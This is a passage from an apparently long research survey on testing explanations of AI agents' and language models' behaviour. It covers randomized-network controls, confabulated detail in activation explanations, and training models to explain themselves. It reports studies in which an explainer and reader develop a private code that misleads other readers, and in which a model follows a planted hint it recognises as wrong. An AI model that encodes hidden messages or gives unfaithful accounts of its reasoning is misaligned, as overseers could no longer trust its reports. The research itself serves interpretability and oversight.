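Suppose robot A's explainer reports "the aisle is blocked" whenever the battery is low and "the battery is low" whenever the aisle is blocked. A reader trained with the explainer would learn that the messages are swapped and lose no information, but a floor manager would go looking for an obstruction when the battery was low. The score would reflect what the trained reader learns about the robot, but not what anyone else would learn. Such codes won't necessarily arise, because developers usually start with models that already know English and often penalise them for drifting away from it.

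Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, looked for codes in natural-language autoencoders, one of the tools that failed to help readers in the CHIVE test. The reader in these systems tries to regenerate a model's activations from the explainer's description of them. If $h$ is the original activation and $\hat h$ the regenerated one, the score is

$$\tilde r = \frac{\cos(\hat h, h) - c_0}{1 - c_0},$$

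where $\cos$ measures how similar the two are and $c_0$ is the average similarity to an unrelated activation. A score of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect reconstruction.

Explanations from a publicly released system for Qwen-2.5-7B scored 0.84. To find out which claims this score depended on, Dingeto changed one specific claim at a time, such as a name, and had the reader try again. Of the 1,517 claims tested, 4.2 per cent lowered the score by more than 0.02 when changed, 2.1 per cent by more than 0.05 and 1.6 per cent by more than 0.10. Paraphrasing whole explanations lowered the score only to 0.75, but masking the words that carry their content lowered it to 0.04. The reader was evidently relying on the gist, so most of the details could have been false with little effect on the score.

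The figure of about 2 per cent is a lower bound, because reconstruction can be insensitive to information that the activation does contain. In a separate check where Dingeto knew that a topic was present, the score recovered it only 28 per cent of the time. If the audit missed specific claims at the same rate, the true share would be about 7.5 per cent, which is still low. The result also depends on careful editing. One language model that Dingeto tried as an editor often also rewrote the text around a claim, which made claims seem grounded about seven times as often as they were.

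In the released system, much of the missing detail was never in the activations. Dingeto looked for codes by training small models on artificial stories whose content was known exactly. In all five runs with standard training, the explainer and reader developed a code. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The explanation placed her at a market with a mirror and scored 0.94. Changing "market" or "mirror" lowered the score by about 0.1, while changing the true name, Mia, lowered it by only 0.01. The reader also relied on a false statement that Mia would later paint, though Dingeto recorded the activation before the model reached that part of the story.

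Testing the explanations on an independent reader, which had never seen this explainer's output, exposed the code. With this reader, the share of grounded claims in the coded parts of the explanations fell from 53–89 per cent to 8–23 per cent. True claims remained grounded, so the independent reader was not simply worse at the task. This is strong evidence of codes in small artificial systems, and Dingeto found similar signs in Pythia-160M, a small model trained on ordinary text. It is not known how common such codes are in larger systems.

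Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, studied false detail in larger autoencoders. A language model split each explanation into claims and checked them against the text the explained model had been reading. In four released systems, it judged 76 to 93 per cent of the claims unsupported or contradicted. For example, one text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but one explanation gave three other names.

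The explanations were still informative to a reader that had not trained with the explainer. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, given only the explanation, correctly answered 79 to 86 per cent of questions about the text's topic, sentiment, grammar and similar properties, and picked the true continuation from ten candidates 97 to 99 per cent of the time. The explanations therefore conveyed general properties in plain English rather than in a purely private code, but surrounded them with invented detail.

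A reader might answer many of these questions from the topic alone. Lek and colleagues therefore also gave the reader a "hard negative", an explanation of a closely related text with a different answer. If the text is "Alice lent Bob a book" and the question is who lent the book, the hard negative describes "Bob lent Alice a book". The measure is

$$\log\frac{p(y \mid z_{\text{matched}})}{p(y \mid z_{\text{hard}})},$$

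where $p(y \mid z)$ is the probability that the reader gives to the correct answer $y$ after seeing explanation $z$. An explanation that mentions only a loan of a book scores zero. When the researchers trained new autoencoders for three models, this measure rose from between 0.6 and 1.1 to between 1.2 and 2.4 within a few hundred training steps. The matched explanation thus went from making the correct answer about two or three times as likely as the hard negative did to making it three to eleven times as likely.

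Unsupported claims and writing faults increased over the same training. An index combining the two correlated with reconstruction quality at 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 in the three models. However, quantities that both rise during training will correlate even if neither causes the other, and a different training signal gave similar accuracy with fewer unsupported claims (61 to 73 per cent, compared with 78 to 84). Better reconstruction can therefore occur without more false detail, though it doesn't prevent it. The judge compared the claims with the text and not with the activations, so a claim that the text doesn't support could still describe something the model had inferred.

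### Convincing explanations of untrained systems

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using a standard analysis, they found parts of its brain whose signals seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. They had run many statistical tests without correcting for how many they ran, so some were bound to give positive results by chance.

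*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "dead salmon" for any method that finds an explanation in a system known to contain none. The usual example of such a system is a neural network with random weights, which has learned nothing. The paper lists many methods that have produced plausible results for these networks, including heatmaps of important pixels and searches for the parts of a network that perform a task.

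The proposed remedy is to test an explanation against an explicit alternative. The researcher applies the same method to $B$ randomized versions of the network and scores each result in the same way. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the score for the real network and $T_b$ the score for randomized version $b$, then

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

estimates how often a network without the learned mechanism would do as well. Twenty randomized versions are enough for a result below 0.05, since the smallest possible value is $1/21 \approx 0.048$. The method does not require any retraining of the network.

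The paper tests this control on probes, which are simple models trained to read a property from another network's activations. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT could tell positive from negative film reviews much better than guessing, but no layer was reliably better than the same layer with random weights. For parts of speech, only the middle layers gave better results than the randomized networks. In a third test, on the locations of named places, the input representations already contained much of the geographic information. Random layers weakened that information, and the last layers of the trained network did clearly better than random ones.

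Random networks can produce these results because they scramble their input without destroying the information in it. A review containing "dreadful" still produces different activations from one containing "delightful". A probe can learn that difference, so its success reflects the text rather than anything the network has learned.

Explanations in words have the same problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used sparse autoencoders to break the activations of Pythia language models into features. A language model described each feature in words, and a reader used the description to judge which words in a text activated the feature. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores were similar whether the weights were trained or random. They fell almost to chance when the researchers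 replaced the input words with random noise, so they depended much more on the text than on training.

The descriptions of the random networks' features may have been true, since those features tended to respond to just one or a few word fragments, which are easy to describe. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as expected of more abstract concepts, but the score did not reflect this. The gap between trained and random networks was wider for small models. Heap and colleagues also cite a study of chess games in which trained networks gave considerably better results than random ones, so the problem may be less severe for some game-playing agents.

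If the input contains enough to produce the explanation, a system that sees only the input should do as well as one that examines the agent. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for explainers that answer questions about a model's activations, such as which currency the country in the text uses. The better of two such explainers averaged 0.64 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.61 with Ministral 8B. The same language models, given only the text and the question, averaged 0.64 and 0.68. When an explainer knew facts that the model under study did not, it tended to answer from its own knowledge, so its explanation may be true of the world but wrong about the agent.

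Researchers can also randomize the explanation method instead of the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed parts of the autoencoder at random starting values, or kept them close to those values, and trained the rest normally. The descriptions of the resulting features scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. The parts kept close to their starting values could still adapt somewhat, so the baseline was not entirely random. Even so, a score that falls by only 0.03 under these restrictions is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the concepts a model uses.

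Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers used saliency maps, which highlight influential parts of the screen, to explain game-playing agents. They found that the explanations were often subjective and impossible to falsify, and proposed testing them by changing the game. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, checked whether the maps from five methods depended on what the agent had learned. They found problems with one method and proposed a fix.

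An untrained agent is not always the right comparison when the question is whether behaviour is easy to understand. A robot with random weights might drive forwards in every situation, and a one-line explanation would predict its behaviour perfectly. The high score would be correct because the behaviour is simple, and it would be misleading only as evidence that the robot had learned a sensible rule. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also leaves studies of what people understand outside its framework, although it warns that tests of usefulness need a comparison with an alternative too.

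An explanation can beat a random network even when another explanation fits equally well. In the paper's example, two components, $A$ and $B$, each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the system outputs 1 if either component does. "The output comes from $A$" and "the output comes from $B$" are equally simple, and both predict every output when nobody intervenes on the system. A researcher has to intervene to tell that both components matter. Forcing $A$ to 1 makes the output 1 even when the input is 0, which the explanation based on $B$ does not predict. Forcing $B$ to 1 refutes the other explanation in the same way.

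### Controls for a study of explanations

Different controls catch different failures, so a study that aims to draw conclusions about an agent needs several of them.

| Control | Failure it catches | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Reader without the explanation, tested partly on the agent's unusual actions | The reader solves the task alone | Accuracy is almost as high as with the explanation |
| Explanation of a similar case with a different answer | The reader ignores the explanation or uses only its topic | The reader's predictions hardly change |
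| Reader with only the explanation, and a baseline that merely names the answer | The explanation leaks the answer | The baseline matches or beats the real explanations |
| Independent reader, with individual claims changed one at a time | The explainer and reader share a code | The score drops with the new reader, or depends on false claims |
| Explainer that sees the situation but not the agent | The explanation comes from general knowledge | The score is as high as for an explainer with access to the agent |
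| Randomized version of the agent | The method explains systems that have learned nothing | Real and randomized agents score alike |

When the readers are language models, most of these controls require only extra runs. People cannot forget an explanation, so a study with human readers needs separate groups or a new set of cases for each condition. Readers also vary in how independent they are of the explainer. Hase and colleagues trained their reader on the explanations it had to interpret, and found that models were better than people at predicting models, while people were better at predicting people. Even a language model that was not trained on the explainer's output may share habits of wording with it that a human reader does not.

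The randomized version should preserve whatever the researcher wants to rule out as the source of the score. For robot B, it could be an imaginary robot that recharges as often as B does, but at random times during the shift. The explainer receives this robot's record in the same format as B's and is asked to explain the timing of its recharges. Any reasons it gives are invented, because the times were random. If readers find them as convincing as the reasons given for B, then convincing reasons are no evidence about B. In a prediction test, explanations of the imaginary robot should not help a reader who already knows how often it recharges. If they do, the test is revealing the answers.

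## How can the agent's share of the score be separated from the explainer's?

With the right controls, researchers can tell whether a score depends on the agent at all, but not how much, because the score also depends on the skill of the explainer and the reader. If explanations of robot A score higher than explanations of robot B, A may be easier to explain, or the explainer may know more about robots like A.

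### Why a success is more informative than a failure

Let $\text{Acc}(a, e, r)$ be the accuracy with which reader $r$ predicts agent $a$ when given an explanation from explainer $e$. The quantity of interest is how well the reader could do with the best possible explanation:

$$V(a, r) = \max_{e}\, \text{Acc}(a, e, r).$$

The explanations need a length limit, because a long enough one could list the agent's action in every situation. Each explainer tested gives a lower bound on $V$. If one explanation passes a sound test with a reader, the behaviour can be explained to that reader, at least in situations like those tested, even if many other explanations have failed. If an explanation fails, $V$ may still be high.

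*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) provides an example of both outcomes. It continues the earlier work in which a language model explains search-and-rescue agents using rules from a decision tree. In a new study, 29 university students predicted an agent's next move before and after reading an explanation. They did significantly better with the rule-based explanations than with none, and about as well as with a human expert's. This is good evidence that the behaviour can be explained to people like them. They did significantly worse with explanations that the language model wrote from samples of the agent's past moves, so a researcher who tested only those would have underestimated how explainable the agents were.

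A failure can have many causes besides the agent. The explainer may be weak, or may lack a word for the pattern that matters. For example, an explainer that has no word for delivery slots could not report that robot B charges between them. The reader may also be badly prepared, as some participants in the Ms. Pacman study by Towers and colleagues were.

Random variation can also be mistaken for failure. Individual accuracy in that study ranged from 6 to 56 per cent, but each person answered only 16 questions, so luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. A hundred equally able people could easily have produced the same range.

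Karvonen and colleagues suggest several reasons why their three tools for reading a model's activations did not help readers in the CHIVE test. The activations may not contain the link between a prompt and the behaviour it causes, in which case a tool would need access to other parts of the network. The link may be there, but current tools may fail to extract it. Or the readers may have needed better instructions. To address this last possibility, the researchers themselves revised the readers' prompts and also had Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings for each tool overnight. Neither attempt helped, so poor instructions are a less likely cause, but the other two explanations remain possible. The researchers also don't know how high a perfect explanation would score, since the effects of some edits may be impossible to predict without running the model. Their result is therefore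 stronger evidence about the tools than about whether the models' behaviour can be explained.

A success can also be due to luck if researchers try many explainers and report only the best. Suppose 20 explainers all have a true accuracy of 0.70, and each is tested on a separate set of 100 situations. The best score will be about 0.79 on average. Researchers can correct for this by retesting the best explainer on new situations.

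### The same agents with different explainers

In the Ms. Pacman study, people identified the same four agents' goals more than twice as often from videos as from saliency maps. The type of explanation also changed which agent seemed clearest, and so which one a researcher would have named the most interpretable. With videos, it was the agent that hunted pills and ghosts; with expected rewards, the one that tried to die; and with descriptions of the next action, the one that tried to survive.

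In *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*, Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) varied the explainer more systematically. They trained one agent to balance a pole on a moving cart (Cartpole) and another to land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander). Seven language models explained the agents' actions in 15 situations from each game. Each model received a description of the game, the situation, the agent's action and a list of how much each feature of the situation had contributed to that action. Experts rated the soundness of each explanation from 0, if it contained an error, to 2, if it was right about what the action does and how it serves the agent's goal.

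The researchers compared three ways of producing explanations. In the simplest, the model reasoned step by step and wrote one explanation. In the search method, it criticised, rewrote and scored its own drafts over four rounds. In the third, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 500 examples per game, written by the reasoning model o1-preview. These are the average soundness scores for five of the models:

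| Explainer | Cartpole, one attempt | Lunar Lander, one attempt | Lunar Lander, search | Lunar Lander, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.90 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.42 | 0.72 | 1.22 | 1.81 |
| GPT-4o | 1.78 | 1.05 | 1.84 | 1.75 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.81 | 1.51 | 1.90 | not tested |
| o1-preview | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | not tested |

Explanations of the same landing agent ranged in soundness from 0.48 to 2.00. Model size was only part of the reason, since fine-tuning raised the smallest model from the lowest score to 1.90. With the search method, Llama 3.1 8B's soundness on Lunar Lander rose from 1.00 to 2.00 when DeepSeek R1 criticised and scored the drafts. "The explainer" therefore has to mean the whole procedure, including the prompt, the training and any other models involved.

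The apparent difference between the two agents also depended on the explainer. With a single attempt, both Llama models and GPT-4o scored 0.61 to 0.73 points lower on Lunar Lander than on Cartpole, while o1-preview got the highest possible score on both. Much of the gap seems to come from the weaker models' poor grasp of how the spacecraft moves, although a harder test might still reveal a difference for o1-preview. The experts also judged only whether the explanations were correct, not whether they helped anyone predict the agents. Since each agent played a different game, even a gap found with every explainer might be due to the game.

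### The same explainer with different behaviour

Zhang and colleagues kept the explainer, GPT-4, the same and varied the behaviour. Their agents move through a grid of 20 rooms, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. Agents with the "Rescue" policy deal with rubble and victims as soon as they find them, while those with the "Search" policy explore every room first. The researchers wrote both policies by hand, so they knew the true reason for each action.

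They compared three kinds of situation. In long-term situations, the agent was more than one step away from its target, such as a pile of rubble. In short-term situations, it would reach its target or finish its task on the next step. In ambiguous situations, both policies would choose the same action now but different actions next. GPT-4 received either the decision-tree rules behind the action, a sample of the agent's past moves, or neither. An expert then checked whether each explanation identified the agent's policy:

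| Situation | Policy | With rules | With past moves | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term | Rescue | 70% | 75% | 25% |
| Long-term | Search | 90% | 40% | 20% |
| Short-term | Rescue | 100% | 75% | 90% |
| Short-term | Search | 100% | 70% | 40% |
| Ambiguous | Rescue | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Ambiguous | Search | 90% | 0% | 0% |

Each figure comes from only 20 explanations, so differences of 10 or 20 points could be due to chance. The larger differences show that an explainer's score can change greatly with the behaviour. When GPT-4 had the rules, it always identified the policy in short-term situations, but it identified the specific target of a long-term action only 75 per cent of the time for Rescue and 25 per cent for Search.

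Such differences can come from the explainer as well as the agent. In ambiguous situations, GPT-4 identified Rescue 60 per cent of the time from past moves but never identified Search. With the rules, it identified both 90 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to assume that an agent on a rescue mission would rescue people. Without the rules to correct this assumption, GPT-4 scored better on Rescue because the agent's behaviour matched what it expected.

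The score also depends on the test. GPT-4 also had to predict the agent's next action from its own explanation. For short-term Rescue situations, its rule-based explanations were right about the policy and the target every time, but only 40 per cent of its predictions were correct. The rules covered the action that completed the current task but little of what the agent would do afterwards. With past moves instead of rules, the explanations were less accurate, but 75 per cent of the predictions were correct.

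### An example with two robots

The numbers in this example are invented. Without an explanation, readers predict robot A's action correctly in 70 per cent of test situations and robot B's in 50 per cent. A weak explainer reports that A recharges when its battery is low, which most readers had already guessed. It also reports that B tends to recharge when few parcels are waiting, which was new to most of them. A strong explainer finds A's 30 per cent battery threshold for recharging and describes how three of the factors in B's policy interact.

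| Measure | Robot A | Robot B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an explanation | 0.70 | 0.50 | A |
| Accuracy with the weak explainer | 0.76 | 0.74 | A |
| Accuracy with the strong explainer | 0.94 | 0.80 | A |
| Simulatability gain, weak explainer | 0.06 | 0.24 | B |
| Simulatability gain, strong explainer | 0.24 | 0.30 | B |
| NSG, weak explainer | 0.20 | 0.48 | B |
| NSG, strong explainer | 0.80 | 0.60 | A |

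With the weak explainer, A's NSG is $0.06/0.30 = 0.20$ and B's is $0.24/0.50 = 0.48$. With the strong explainer, A's is $0.24/0.30 = 0.80$ and B's is $0.30/0.50 = 0.60$. So a researcher who ranked the robots by NSG would put B first with the weak explainer and A first with the strong one, although readers always predict A better.

Simulatability gain and NSG measure only what an explanation adds, so an agent gets no credit for behaviour that is clear without one. They are suitable for comparing explanations of the same agent. For comparing agents, the accuracy that readers reach with an explanation is more relevant, and researchers should report it next to the accuracy without one.

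The same thing happens with real models. Of the 18 language models in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Gemini 3 Flash was the easiest to predict, with or without explanations, but ranked only tenth on NSG.

Accuracy is itself biased towards agents that do the same thing most of the time. To compare how well readers understand the two recharging policies, researchers could choose situations in which both robots recharge equally often.

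### Crossing agents, explainers and readers

To separate the contributions, researchers can have every explainer explain every agent to every reader. All the agents should face the same situations, as they did in the Ms. Pacman study, and the explainers should have the same length limit and the same access to each agent. Each comparison within this crossed design answers a different question:

| What changes | What stays the same | What a difference shows |
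|---|---|---|
| Whether the reader has an explanation | Agent, reader, situations | How much the explanation adds for this reader |
| The explainer | Agent, reader, situations | How much the result depends on the explainer |
| The reader | Agent, explanation, situations | How much the result depends on the reader's knowledge and skill |
| The agent | Explainer, reader, situations | Which agent this reader predicts better with this explainer |
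| Nothing | Everything | How much results vary by chance |

The first comparison gives the simulatability gain. A single equation can represent the whole design:

$$\text{Acc}(a,e,r) = \mu + A_a + E_e + R_r + (AE)_{ae} + (AR)_{ar} + (ER)_{er} + \text{remainder}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average. The terms $A_a$, $E_e$ and $R_r$ show how far the average for each agent, explainer or reader lies above or below $\mu$. The terms in brackets are interactions. For example, $(AE)_{ae}$ is positive if explainer $e$ explains agent $a$ better than expected from their separate averages. The remainder contains noise and any effect specific to one combination of agent, explainer and reader.

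The agent's share is $A_a$, but it is only useful if the interactions are small. In the invented example, accuracy averages 0.85 for A and 0.77 for B across the two explainers, a difference of 0.08. The strong explainer averages 0.12 more than the weak one. But A's lead over B is 0.02 with the weak explainer and 0.14 with the strong one, so the lead varies by 0.12, more than its average size. A researcher could reasonably report that A is easier to predict than B with both explainers, but not that A's lead is 0.08 whoever explains the behaviour.

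Detecting small differences also requires many tests. If researchers tested each robot on 100 separate situations, the difference of 0.02 with the weak explainer would have a standard error of about 0.06. They would need about 3,700 situations per robot to reduce the standard error to 0.01, though possibly fewer if they used the same situations for both robots.

The test of borrowed explanations in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* comes close to a crossed design. These are the average NSG scores for the top three models in each family, in per cent:

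| Family whose behaviour readers predicted | With its own explanations | With borrowed explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 |

The order is almost the same in both columns, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores shrinks only from 5.7 to 5.2 percentage points. Most of the difference between families therefore seems to come from the behaviour that readers had to predict rather than from who explained it. Claude's low NSG does not mean that its behaviour was hard to predict. The comparison is also not fully crossed, because the researchers matched explanations by answer and left out readers from the explainer's family, so each family's score comes from a slightly different mix of questions, explainers and readers.

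The study's five readers largely agreed about which of the 18 models had the better explanations. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.75, equivalent to an average rank correlation of about 0.69 between pairs of readers. But the readers differed in how much they gained from the explanations. By the study's accuracy figures, NSG was 33 to 36 per cent for the three readers with the lowest baselines and 23 to 24 per cent for the two with the highest. Scores from studies with different readers are therefore not directly comparable, even if the rankings are.

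Other studies have found large interactions. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to explain its own behaviour, then gave the same explanations to five readers. The explanations helped the weakest readers but made the strongest ones less accurate. The strong readers could already predict well from the conversation, and specific, often wrong claims in the explanations misled them. A study with only one reader could have found that the explanations helped or that they hurt, depending on which reader it used.

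The score can also depend on the match between explainer and reader. Belouadah and colleagues had three language models score the explanations of the game-playing agents alongside the experts. The models sometimes rejected a sound explanation because its wording differed from the description of the game, as when they treated "assists rightward movement" as contradicting "increases rightward movement". The problem largely disappeared when the explainer and the judge came from the same model family.

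Researchers also cannot always rank explainers from weak to strong. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares several models trained to describe features inside Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 out of 100 for agreement with reference descriptions, while the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 64. The larger model represents information differently and needs a conversion step to read the smaller one's activations. Training this step in advance raised the larger model's score to 74. These explanations concern a network's internal features more than its behaviour, but they show that a more capable explainer can do worse because it is a poor match for the agent. A crossed design should therefore include explainers of different kinds as well as different sizes.

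### What a better explainer could change

Even a perfect crossed design covers only the explainers that researchers include. In the robot example, a later explainer might discover that B's choices closely follow the delivery lorries' timetable, which neither of the first two had considered. If this raised readers' accuracy for B to 0.97, B would overtake A's best score of 0.94 without any change in either robot. A better explanation of A may also exist, though A's score has less room to improve.

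An upper limit is available when an agent acts partly at random. If $\pi(u \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $u$ in situation $s$, no reader can expect to do better than to predict the most likely action each time:

$$V(a, r) \le \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\max_u \pi(u \mid s)\Big].$$

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* estimated upper limits that, converted from NSG to accuracy, are about 94 per cent for Qwen3-32B and 97 per cent for Gemma 3 27B. With the models' own explanations, readers reached about 81 per cent for both. The best possible explanations would therefore give an accuracy of 81 to 94 per cent for Qwen and 81 to 97 per cent for Gemma. These ranges overlap almost entirely, so the study can't show which model's behaviour is more explainable in principle. The true maximum may also be well below the limit, since an explanation of one answer could hardly convey what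 the model would do in every other case.

Researchers can make a failure more informative by showing that the rest of the test works. If the same explainer and reader succeed with another agent in the same situations, the failure isn't due to a generally incompetent explainer or a reader who misunderstood the task. Researchers can also give the reader a correct description of the policy, if one exists. If readers still can't predict robot B from its full formula, the formula is too hard for them to apply, and a better explainer would have to find a simpler description.

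If the set of possible explanations is small enough, testing all of them can show that none describes the agent well. For example, an engineer could test every rule of the form "B recharges when its battery falls below $x$ per cent", with $x$ from 1 to 99, on a large sample of situations. If the best rule matched B's choices only 70 per cent of the time, no explanation of that form could describe B well, whoever wrote it. A rule that also mentioned the parcel queue might do better, but the number of rules to check grows quickly with each added feature.

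## What happens when explainers or agents are trained to raise the score?

Researchers can use an explanation's score as a training reward as well as a measurement. Training can raise the score by improving the explanation or by changing the behaviour to fit it. For robot B, an engineer could train an explainer to describe how the robot weighs its battery level against the parcel queue. The engineer could instead retrain B to recharge at 30 per cent battery, which would make A's one-line rule true of both robots. Only the change in behaviour can make the robot itself more interpretable, because a better explainer leaves B's behaviour unchanged and doesn't help an onlooker who never receives its explanations.

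Behaviour can be easy to explain and still be bad. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) give the example of a language model that refuses requests if and only if they contain the word "bomb". One short sentence describes this policy completely and accurately. But the model would refuse to help with a school essay on the atomic bomb, and would answer a request for a nerve gas recipe. The explanation is still useful to someone monitoring the model, because it reveals both kinds of mistake.

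### Training explanations with planted hints

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained language models to write chains of thought that help a reader predict the models' answers. The model answers a question twice, once with a hint and once without. The reader, also a language model, sees the hinted question with the model's chain of thought and answer, and predicts the model's answer without the hint. If the prediction is wrong, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the chain of thought until the reader predicts correctly, up to a limit of ten attempts.

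Training then makes the successful chains of thought more likely and the unsuccessful ones less likely. If $e^+$ is a chain of thought and answer that led to a correct prediction for question $x$, and $e^-$ is one that led to a wrong prediction, the loss to be minimised is

$$L = -R\log p(e^+ \mid x) - 0.4\,R\log\big(1 - p(e^- \mid x)\big).$$

The weight $R$ rises to 5 when the chain of thought makes the difference between a right and a wrong prediction, judged against a reader who sees only the answer.

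This reward can make a model's explanations more faithful without improving its behaviour, because it does not discourage the model from following hints. In one physics question, a comment marked as correct the wrong answer that doubling the Sun's mass would quadruple its pull on Mars. Before training, gpt-oss-120b simply gave that answer. After training, it worked out that the pull would only double and noted that the comment seemed wrong, but still chose the marked answer.

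In the headline result with planted hints, training raised the score by 35 points. The score is the geometric mean of the share of hint-driven answers that the reader detects and the share of unaffected answers that the reader recognises as unaffected. On one dataset, the reader detected 87 per cent of hint-driven answers after training, up from 12 per cent, while false alarms stayed below 3 per cent. Telling a model exactly how the test worked raised the score by only 11 points, compared with 36 for training in the same experiment.

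On more general questions, the gain was only about 2 points. A language model wrote related questions, for example by changing "most" to "least", and the researchers kept those on which the studied model's answer differed from what the reader expected. Karvonen and colleagues cite the fall from 35 to 2 as evidence that results with hints may overstate how well a method works in general. However, the 2 points measure ordinary accuracy, while the 35 points measure a geometric mean. The two scales can differ widely. Hints changed about 35 per cent of gpt-oss-120b's answers to one set of exam questions, so a reader who never suspected the hint would have an accuracy of 65 per cent but a geometric mean of zero.

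Even the 2 points did not always come from better explanations. On two of the four datasets, readers who never saw the chain of thought also improved, so the model's answers had become easier to predict. On the other two, the chain of thought's contribution to accuracy rose from 1.5 points to 2.4 on one and 3 on the other. There was no gain on a fifth dataset, of factual exam questions.

Hase and Potts suggest that the model may lack information about what it needs to explain. In a further experiment, they put the hint only in the question the reader had to make a prediction about. The trained model then guessed which hint to discuss, so a remark about a comment in the question did not help the reader when the hint was a professor's opinion.

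### Training on behaviour from real conversations

Karvonen and colleagues trained models on data from CHIVE, their pipeline for investigating surprising behaviour in real conversations. In one version, they trained each model to answer yes or no when asked whether a certain edit to the prompt would change its behaviour, using about 37,000 questions for Qwen3-8B and about 40,000 for Qwen3.5-397B. Both models became much better at predicting their own behaviour in new cases, including prompts from a source not used in training. They did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from reading the same conversations.

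When the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on the data about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the same was true with the roles reversed. The training data apparently taught general facts about how each model behaves, which another model could learn equally well. The models' success at predicting their own behaviour therefore does not show that they had learned to introspect.

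In another version, the models learned to write full explanations, the ones that helped weak readers but misled strong ones. A test with hints shows how such training can go wrong. The models judged stories about personal disputes after the user had given an opinion, and then had to say whether that opinion had affected the verdict, or explain the verdict in their own words. The table shows how often they attributed the verdict to the user's opinion:

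| Model and task | When the opinion had changed the verdict | When it had made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, yes or no, untrained | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, yes or no, trained | 82% | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B, explanation, untrained | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B, explanation, trained | 84% | 82% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, explanation, untrained | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, explanation, trained | 61% | 31% |

Qwen3-8B learned to attribute its answers to the user's opinion almost regardless of the opinion's effect. Counting only the cases in which the opinion mattered would have made this look like an improvement in its explanations from 1 to 84 per cent. The larger model learned to distinguish those cases from the ones in which the opinion did not matter, though not reliably.

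Karvonen and colleagues think their tests may understate what the models learned, because a largely correct explanation may not address the specific edit a reader is asked about. When a behaviour had one clear trigger, trained models mentioned that trigger more often than untrained ones. But they treat this result as preliminary, because the same pipeline produced both the training data and the test.

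Training a model to explain itself can also change the behaviour it is supposed to explain. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behaviour, with a penalty that kept its behaviour close to the original. Some answers changed anyway. Where the old and new behaviour differed, the model's explanations matched the new behaviour in 79 per cent of cases with exam hints, 82 per cent with personal disputes and 63 per cent with refusals. A model that had merely memorised its training data would have continued to describe the old behaviour. Without the penalty, behaviour drifted further and the explanations fitted the old behaviour better than the new.

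### Rewarding explanations that reveal the decision

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Translate Policy to Language*, reward an explainer when a reader can work out the agent's decision from the explanation. They show the explainer only the situation, such as the positions and health of units in the strategy game StarCraft II, so it cannot simply restate the decision and has to reason towards it.

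The reward comes sentence by sentence. Let $p_k$ be the estimated probability that a reader gives to the agent's actual decision after the first $k$ sentences. Sentence $k$ earns

$$r_k = p_k - p_{k-1}.$$

These rewards add up to $p_n - p_0$ over an explanation of $n$ sentences, which is the total increase in the probability of the right decision. This is close to a simulatability gain. The explainer also earns a bonus if the reader's final prediction is correct. The language models that act as readers make mistakes, so the researchers train another model to estimate what the probabilities would be without that noise.

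GPT-4o, which took no part in providing the rewards, recovered 76.4 per cent of the StarCraft decisions from the resulting explanations. It recovered 58.2 per cent when the explainer had only imitated sample explanations, and 64.0 per cent when the rewards came directly from the noisy readers. Hiding explicit statements of the decision lowered accuracy by only 2 to 4 points across three tasks. In a test with 45 people on mathematics problems, accuracy was 89.2 per cent, compared with 63.5 per cent for the better of two rival methods, though each person saw only three examples.

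These results are good evidence that the gains extend to new readers, but weaker evidence that the explanations are faithful. The main comparisons do not include a reader without an explanation. In the exam-question examples, the decision the reader has to recover is also the correct answer, so an explainer could raise its score by getting better at the questions without learning anything about the agent. The StarCraft results are more informative because the reader has to recover what a particular agent did.

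### Training behaviour to match a stated rule

Pres and colleagues developed a method, Self-CTRL, that can change the explanation, the behaviour or both. Their main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B and requests that a model might reasonably refuse. It works as follows:

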